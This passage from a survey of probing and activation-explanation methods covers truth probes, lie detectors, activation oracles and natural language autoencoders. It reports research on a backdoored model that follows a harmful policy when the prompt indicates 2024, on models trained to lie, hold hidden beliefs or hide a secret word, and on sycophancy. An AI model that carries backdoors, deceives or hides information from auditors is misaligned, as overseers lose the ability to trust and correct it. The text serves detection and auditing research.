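The ELMo and BERT results are now mainly of historical interest, but the controls they led to are still in use. Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies include a control-task baseline, use the simplest probe that works, report results for all layers instead of only the best one, and repeat the experiment with different random seeds and data splits. They also advise comparing results with those of probes on random representations, and using description length when complexity is in question. They require an intervention to support any claim that the model uses the probed property.

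Recent studies choose controls to fit their questions. Diego-Simón and colleagues use the untransformed hidden states and constructed sentences, Vigneaux and colleagues use the model trained on shuffled text, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses online description length. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) keeps Hewitt and Manning's procedure but compares the probe's distances between the same pair of words under different sentence conditions. It reports differences of about 5 to 20 percent of the average distance, which a score that only counts correct links could easily miss.

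Fewer controls are necessary when the goal is to detect something. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a model with a hidden trigger: it behaved normally until the prompt indicated the year 2024, and then followed a harmful policy. The detector was the difference between two average hidden states,

$$u = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{"yes"}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{"no"}),$$

taken from prompts in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and the answer is "yes" or "no". Projected onto $u$, a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 percent of the time. The experimenters' explanation was that the two kinds of prompt lie so far apart that many other directions would have separated them as well. The detector works as an alarm, but its success does not show that $u$ is the model's own representation of danger.

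## Testing probes on new data and against the shape of the representation

A probe can use anything that correlates with its label in the training data. Held-out examples from the same source will not reveal this, because they contain the same correlations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example of a classifier for pictures of cows and camels. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier may learn to recognise the ground, and then it will call a cow on sand a camel.

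Suppose a hidden state has the form $h = y\,v + c\,u$, where $y$ is the target property, $c$ is a correlate, both are $+1$ or $-1$, and the directions $v$ and $u$ are at right angles. A mass-mean probe takes the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes as its direction $\theta$. If $c = y$ throughout the training data, then $\theta = 2(v + u)$. On new data where the correlate always has the opposite value, the probe computes

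$$\theta \cdot h = 2y\,\big(\lVert v \rVert^2 - \lVert u \rVert^2\big).$$

The probe is always right if $v$ is longer than $u$ and always wrong if $u$ is longer. A strong correlate can therefore push accuracy far below chance. The number of the nearest noun can be such a correlate when the probe is meant to detect the subject's number.

### Grammaticality and language proficiency

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) fitted mass-mean probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using hidden states from 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took each hidden state from the last layer at the final punctuation mark. Most of their sentences come in pairs with nearly the same words, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They counted a probe as successful if its accuracy was significantly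 higher, by at least 5 points, than that of probes fitted on shuffled labels.

They fitted a probe on each of 40 datasets and tested it on all 40, so a probe fitted on misplaced words like "ever" was also tested on errors of verb agreement. Accuracy was 6.6 percent higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, and 14 percent higher at the word where the error first shows. One token earlier, where neither sentence contains an error yet, the probes detected nothing in any model. The share of successful probes is a poorer measure of the loss, because most of the 1,600 combinations pair different phenomena and leaving out the rest could not change the average much. It fell by only 2.2 percent on average.

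Li and Kim also tested some likely correlates. Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so they fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. The largest resulting drop in any model's accuracy was 3.2 points. To rule out plausibility, truth and similar properties, they took the mass-mean direction $\phi$ for such a property and removed it from the probe:

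$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi.$$

This hardly changed the results, whereas removing the average direction of other grammaticality probes left the probe unable to detect errors. However, even in the five strongest models, the probes classified only about 67 percent of English sentences correctly. When Li and Kim fitted probes on English and tested them on five other languages, performance fell only a little in the two Llama models but a great deal in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

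Probes for language proficiency transferred much less well. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, collected 6,049 essays by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages. Each essay has a label on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2, with the top two levels merged. They trained five kinds of probe on seven embedding models, which are language models adapted to turn whole texts into vectors. Their measure was quadratic weighted kappa,

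$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of essays with true level $i$ and predicted level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if predictions and levels were unrelated. The score is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. A mistake of two levels counts four times as much as a mistake of one.

Probes on hidden states scored 0.587 on average when training and test essays came from the same mixture of corpora, and 0.379 when the test corpus was absent from training. A baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the advantage of hidden states over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Neither larger models nor non-linear probes prevented the drop.

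A probe can rule out much of the proficiency scale by identifying which corpus an essay comes from, without assessing the writing. Only two of the 806 Italian essays are above level B1, while only one of the 488 essays in one of the English corpora is below it. This shortcut does not help the probe on corpora absent from its training data. Li and Kim's paired sentences give a probe much less opportunity to use such shortcuts, because the sentences in a pair have different labels but share a topic and most of their words.

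The labels are also less consistent in the proficiency data. One corpus averages the judgments of three raters, another converts a ranking by 37 judges, and a third uses the level of the course the learner was taking, so a probe could predict an essay's quality correctly and still not match its label. The two studies also use different standards for success. The proficiency probes stayed well above chance on new corpora, so many of them might have counted as successful by Li and Kim's criterion.

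### When the data become less informative

A lower score on new data does not have to mean that the hidden states are worse there. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score between two reference points. The floor $\rho^2_O$ is how well some simple part of the input already predicts the property, and the ceiling $\rho^2_I$ is how well the full input could predict it. The normalised score is

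$$U = \frac{R^2_H - \rho^2_O}{\rho^2_I - \rho^2_O},$$

where $R^2_H$ is the share of the property's variance that the probe explains. Garg trained transformers on a statistical task for which both reference points have exact values. On a new kind of data the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. $U$ went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the new data held less information about the property, and the hidden states captured as large a share of it as before. In the proficiency study, the three simple measurements serve as a floor, but without a ceiling we cannot tell how much of the drop comes from inconsistent labels.

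A similar question arises with probes that predict whether a model will succeed at a task. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on hidden states from the end of a maths problem, before the model had written anything. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, can reason briefly or at length before it answers, and they trained a separate probe for each setting. They counted a problem as solved if the most frequent of five answers was correct. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen solved problem higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one, which is 0.5 by chance.

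| Reasoning | Problems solved | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words of the question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

At the high setting, the non-linear probe recovers most of the loss. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the information is still there but harder to separate with a linear probe. They may be right, but the non-linear probe did no better than the linear one at the medium setting. When they had the probes predict the share of successful attempts on another set of problems, the non-linear probe did far worse at the high setting (a rank correlation of 0.11, against 0.40). The words of the question also became less predictive with longer reasoning, so part of the decline may have nothing to do with how the model arranges its hidden states, because success may depend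 more on reasoning the model has yet to do.

### Probes for truth

A probe that could tell whether a model represents a statement as true would be of great practical use, since it might reveal when the model is lying. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on the hidden states of statements labelled true or false. They trained on five topics, tested on a sixth, and reported good accuracy. Burns and colleagues had already proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It takes pairs consisting of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

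$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80 percent on many datasets.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated both experiments on LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other topics correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific statements, but only 37 to 41 percent of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53 to 60 percent. The contrast-consistent probes reached a low loss but were only 50 to 57 percent accurate. In the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one,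 so they had mostly learned to detect "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better data would solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is uncontroversial, and for those, "true" largely coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". The method without labels has a similar weakness. For any property $P$ of sentences,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1,$$

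so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would satisfy the consistency requirement as well as a probe for truth.

Later work partly explains the failure on negations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on such statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well.

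As in the calculation with $v$ and $u$, the hidden states in early layers vary mostly along a direction that separates true from false in affirmative statements and does the reverse in negated ones. A representation of whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. At layer 7, this direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance, while a direction that works for both kinds of statement explained about 10 percent. By the middle layers, the second direction dominates.

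This does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed the last layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer to negations depends more on the language model than on the probe, which would fit both findings.

Other failures remain in the middle and late layers. Poulis and colleagues asked whether "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" was true of a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on this task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the task itself. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one.

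Two studies seem to disagree about whether a general truth direction exists. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven question-answering and maths datasets. Probes transferred between the factual recall datasets but not between most other pairs, and training on six datasets did not produce a good probe for the seventh. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found good transfer in Llama-3.3-70B among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. Transfer failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to please a user and when the prompt told it to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the instructions. Yet a single probe trained on all these domains did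 well on all of them.

The results are compatible because Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on domains it had been trained on, while Azizian and colleagues tested theirs on a dataset left out of training. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it did only slightly worse than seven separate probes and about as well as a probe made by summing their weights. Summing works because directions at right angles barely interfere with each other, so a sum of seven unrelated detectors can look like one general detector. Ying and colleagues consider this explanation for their general direction, which slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers when they added it to the model's computation.

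They also found a better way to predict transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probe directions counts all dimensions equally, although hidden states hardly vary along most of them. Weighting the dimensions by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data gives

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This measure explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary measure. The low ordinary similarities that Azizian and colleagues report are therefore weak evidence that the representations are separate, but this does not weaken the evidence from failures of transfer.

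Tests on lying have been discouraging. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character, so that a probe couldn't tell them apart just by detecting role play. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 models told or encouraged to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. But the detectors based on hidden states did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still reached 0.82 balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

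Researchers are trying to improve transfer by training probes on many different datasets. This helps, but the datasets cannot cover every kind of lie. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) investigates another approach, which is to remove confounding differences between the answers in a single dataset before training.

### Does a successful linear probe show a linear representation?

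Researchers often treat a successful linear probe as evidence that the model represents the property as a direction. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that this test is too easy to pass. Take many cosine functions of the input with random frequencies and shifts, and use their values as a vector. A linear probe on this vector adds up waves in whatever proportions fit best, and with enough waves such a sum can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the input. If the property is such a function, the probe will succeed, although nobody trained the vector to represent anything. More exactly, let $z(x)$ be the property and $f(x)$ the random features. Under mild conditions, for any error $\epsilon > 0$ and a large enough number of features, there is very probably a matrix $W$ with

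$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f(x) - z(x) \rVert^2 \le \epsilon.$$

The theorem does not give a practical number of features, so only experiments can show whether it matters for a real model. Probes succeed on untrained encoders, which suggests that it sometimes does.

As a two-dimensional example of what a probe can leave out, let $z$ be uniformly distributed between $-1$ and $1$, and let the representation be the steep parabola $f(z) = (z,\, 5z^2)$. A linear probe recovers $z$ perfectly from the first coordinate. But a linear function of $z$ explains only 13 percent of the variance in $f$, because the rest is in the second coordinate, which the probe doesn't use.

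Kutluozen and colleagues call a representation a linear world model of certain factors if it is a linear map of those factors plus a small remainder. They propose three diagnostics for it. Reverse predictivity runs the probe backwards and measures how well a linear map from the factors predicts the representation:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}\, z(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E} f \rVert^2}.$$

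Here $W_{\text{rev}}$ and $\mu$ are the matrix and constant that fit best. For the parabola, $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ is 0.13, while the ordinary (forward) $R^2$ is 1. With $r$ independent factors, $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ cannot exceed the share of variance in the representation's $r$ largest principal components, the directions along which it varies most. Dividing $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ by this ceiling makes models easier to compare.

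Spectral concentration measures whether those leading directions are linear functions of the factors. It rescales the top $r$ components to equal variance and then computes $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ on them. The transfer diagnostic trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another, much as the studies of grammar and truth do. A low result on any of the three counts against a linear world model, but high results do not prove one exists.

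Kutluozen and colleagues tested the diagnostics on a simulation with two known factors, which they passed through 256 random cosines and then through a small network 1,024 units wide. They trained two versions of the network to output the factors, one with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and one without. Both had a forward $R^2$ of 1.000, but the reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it. Reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the factors into the directions with the most variance. An untrained network also had a forward $R^2$ of about 1, but its reverse $R^2$ was only about 0.2. The transfer diagnostic did not distinguish the two trained networks.

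The only real models they tested were vision models. In the main test, they probed DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The forward $R^2$ averaged 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for the same network with random weights, so random features alone could not explain the probe's success. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. When they changed the drawing style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the random one. Across all models and datasets, the factors accounted for at most about half of what the ceiling allowed.

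Kutluozen and colleagues expect the diagnostics to work on language models once researchers specify which factors to test. Applying them to grammatical number would be hard. The hidden state at "cabinet" also encodes the word itself, its position and much else, so number would have a low reverse $R^2$ even if the model encoded it along a straight line. A low value would show that number does not dominate the hidden state, but hardly anyone believes it does. It would not refute the linear representation hypothesis, which allows many concepts to share one hidden state. The first two diagnostics also favour properties with large variance, and under superposition a linear probe can miss a property that the model encodes linearly. Transfer is therefore the most useful of the three diagnostics for a single property such as number.

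## Explanations of hidden states written by a second language model

A probe can only assign labels its designer chose. Newer methods pass hidden states to a language model, which describes them in plain English or answers questions about them. An auditor could then look for information that a model's outputs don't reveal, without first guessing what it is and collecting labelled examples. But readers may believe a fluent explanation even when it isn't faithful to the hidden states.

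### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take a copy of the target model (the model under study) and fine-tune it to answer questions about the target's hidden states. The resulting oracle works as follows:

1. Run the target on a text and store the hidden states $v_1, \dots, v_K$ of $K$ tokens at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The placeholders are ordinary question marks.
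3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add one stored vector at each placeholder.
4. Let the oracle finish its computation and write an answer.

If $h_i$ is the oracle's own hidden state at placeholder $i$, the addition is

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The scaling gives the inserted vector the same length as $h_i$, so only its direction carries information. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to $h_i$ because replacing $h_i$ made the hidden states grow too large during training.

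The roughly one million training examples come from three tasks. In the first, the oracle answers questions about the target's instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets. In the third and largest, it predicts up to 20 tokens just before or after the stretch of text that produced the hidden states. This last task can use any text because it needs no labels.

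In some tests, the oracle must report information that appears nowhere in the text. In the secret-word task, researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and took hidden states from "My name is" followed by a name. Oracles for the open models correctly answered about 14 percent of questions about that person, such as their favourite food, compared with about 5 percent without oracle training. No oracle had been trained on hidden states from a fine-tuned model.

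### Natural language autoencoders

Most of an oracle's question-answering ability depends on training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without such questions. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both made from the target. The verbalizer receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training minimises the average squared error,

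$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output and every $h$ has length one. The share of variance explained is

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average hidden state $\bar h$, and 1 if reconstruction is perfect.

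The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely.

This loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be computing at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from hidden states, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE between 0.3 and 0.4, which reinforcement learning raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated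 them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. One drawback of the warm start is that the verbalizer begins by imitating another model's guesses.

An NLA also makes it possible to edit a hidden state by editing its description. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the hidden state. The rhyme changed as intended in about half of the attempts. However, the edit may simply have promoted the word "mouse", which was in the edited description. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt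 rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, and a random vector had less effect. These edits suggest that the model uses something the descriptions capture, but they do not confirm every claim in a description.

### Does the describer read the hidden state or guess?

The worry that a probe may work out the answer itself is more serious when the probe is a language model, because it has already learned English grammar and a great deal about the world. Suppose an oracle receives the hidden state at "cabinet" and must classify the subject as singular or plural. It could reconstruct "The keys to the cabinet" from that state and apply its own grammar, and it would answer correctly even if the target model had no representation of "subject". Researchers call this text inversion.

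Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that earlier benchmarks could not rule out that the describer, the model that explains the hidden states, recovers the input text from them and answers from its own knowledge. They used six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B, a trained describer given the hidden states and the ordinary model given only the text both averaged 64 percent. With Ministral-8B, the text alone gave better results (68 percent against 61). They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states. Answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as the describer on most kinds of question.

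To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned targets on facts about invented people. The describer named a person's country correctly 72 percent of the time when the facts matched the name's ethnic associations, 3 percent when they shuffled the facts, and never when the countries were invented too. Then they taught invented facts to the describer but not to the target. A faithful describer should have failed, but this one gave the "correct" answer in 12 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the attribute, and so attributed facts to the target that it had never learned. Some of these answers may be luck, as each attribute had at most ten possible values.

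Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did somewhat better on shuffled facts, perhaps because of their broader training. But *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found little sign that the released oracles could distinguish different hidden states behind the same words. Jakkli and colleagues collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from a model's reasoning about complete problems, and inserted the same phrases into its reasoning about versions that lacked necessary information. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. When asked to predict the result of an arithmetic problem, it kept producing numbers such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem was.

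Jakkli and colleagues also tested an oracle on topics that Chinese models censor, without giving it any hidden states. Its answers were as good as with hidden states, or better, because it was a fine-tuned copy of the Chinese model Qwen and its weights already contained the censored facts. In their most encouraging result, they pushed a target's hidden states slightly toward pirate talk, and the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the target's output.

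Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of the poor results come from the oracles' habit of answering "No". On one test for sycophancy (adapting an answer to please the user), an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. This habit cannot fully explain Jakkli and colleagues' results on sycophancy, where the AUROC was only about 0.55 to 0.60, unless they computed it from bare yes-or-no answers. Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on questions about what the target would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but they call the gains in capability marginal.

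### Confabulation

Descriptions from NLAs often include false details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text given to the target model. For four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, 76 to 93 percent of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. One text gave a performer's real name, but the description gave three different wrong names.

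The same descriptions were useful, however. A judge model that read only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. To check that this was more than a matter of topic, Lek and colleagues used pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked who lent the book and computed

$$\log \frac{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{matching description})}{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{description of the other sentence})}.$$

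A description that mentions only the lending of a book scores zero. The average score rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 after the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4 early in reinforcement learning. At a score of 1.2, the matching description makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. An index that averages the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in Claude models. These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies used different models and judges, and part of the rise in the index comes from worse writing.

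A false claim can help reconstruction if it is related to the text's actual content. If an explanation names the wrong king of a Korean dynasty, the reconstructor can still infer that the text is about that dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, but deleting related false claims hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The differences were too noisy to verify individual claims.

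Lek and colleagues identify another weakness of the loss. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all hidden states that could have led to description $z$. Since hidden states and reconstructions have length one, the lowest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert.$$

Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the reconstruction error doesn't change and the verbalizer gets no extra reward. An alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise, as "horizontal" does. Its descriptions were about as useful as those from standard NLAs. Most of their claims were still unsupported, but the share fell from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 for Gemma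 and from 81 to 73 for Apertus.

These percentages do not directly measure faithfulness, because a correct claim about what the model is about to write may have no support in the text so far, and a claim that matches the text may describe nothing the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more often true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, and these findings may not hold for claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

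### Confidence and calibration

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether an oracle's confidence can identify its correct answers. They used the secret-word task with four oracles, built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Twenty secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 samples per oracle and method. They took the hidden states from the prompts and used the same prompts for all twenty words, so an oracle that did not use the hidden states could be right at most 5 percent of the time.

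They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Of the $N$ answers, $n_b$ fall in bin $b$, and a score of zero is perfect. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers. The table gives the range over the four oracles.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
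|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The written number is uninformative because the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Forced choice works best because it excludes generic words such as "secret" and "password", which can otherwise displace the right answer. When the free answer named none of the twenty words, forced choice still found the secret word in a third to a half of cases. The written answer therefore often leaves out information that the oracle has.

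An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidates, so agreement among samples is the more practical measure. Bauer and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy on the secret-word task from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the items passed, so the filter discarded roughly three-fifths of the correct answers. An auditor also cannot use agreement to detect errors that the oracle makes consistently.

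### Concepts an oracle fails to report

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles trained on a model's own hidden states were worse at finding that model's secret than oracles trained on other models. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the original model and on the fine-tuned copies. For models that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word task, the original model's oracle named the word in 94 percent of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it in 71 percent, and those trained on a model with the same secret in 35 percent. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret.

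The failure was specific to the word. On a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. This is probably because the hidden states used for training contain traces of the secret throughout, but the correct answers never mention it, so the oracle learns to ignore those traces.

A linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own hidden states, but this is weak evidence on its own because the probe may have detected some other trace of the fine-tuned model. Stronger evidence is that removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 made the word more probable again, so at least some of the information had reached the oracle. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent, especially if the auditor has no version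 of the model from before it learned the secret.

### Controls for written explanations

The workshop version of *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) recommends running the oracle without hidden states and using tasks that text inversion cannot solve. Evaluators should also have a capable model answer the same questions from the text alone. If either baseline does as well as the oracle with hidden states, the oracle's answers are not evidence about the target's internal state.

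A better test keeps the visible text fixed and varies the hidden state, as the secret-word task does. This is difficult for grammatical number, because changing the subject from "key" to "keys" also changes the text. A researcher would have to edit number in the hidden state directly and check whether the description changes with it. To show that the model uses number, the researcher would also have to show that the edit affects the model's choice between "is" and "are".

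Checking an individual claim requires repeated sampling. When the oracle doesn't report a concept, researchers need a test with that concept planted to show that the oracle could have reported it. Accuracy also depends on the layer. Torrielli and colleagues' Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right 6 percent of the time with hidden states from halfway through the target model's layers, but 41 percent of the time with states from three quarters of the way through.

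Important claims based on these descriptions also need evidence from a source other than the model that writes them. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

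## Changing a represented property to see whether the model uses it

A probe or a written description can show what a hidden state contains, but researchers have to change the hidden state to test whether the model uses that information. They can remove a property, so that the state no longer indicates whether the subject is singular or plural, or replace its value, so that the state indicates a singular subject instead of a plural one.

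### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to test whether a model uses a property by removing it. The method erases a property such as part of speech from BERT's hidden states, passes the edited states to the layer that predicts words, and measures how much the predictions change. If the model relied on the property, its predictions should get worse. The main finding was that high probe accuracy does not mean the model uses the property to predict words.

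The simplest way to erase a property is to remove the hidden state's component along the direction $w$ of a linear probe:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Removing the probe's direction from the model's states makes the probe give the same answer for every sentence, but a new probe can often find the property along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a new probe on the projected states, removes its direction too, and repeats until new probes do no better than chance. Each round also removes anything else the model had encoded along that direction, so a drop in performance is hard to interpret without comparing it with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

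*LEACE* (2023) does the job in one step, with a closed formula. Let $\mu$ be the average hidden state, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and $c$ the vector of covariances between each entry of the hidden state and the label. For a property with two values and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c.$$

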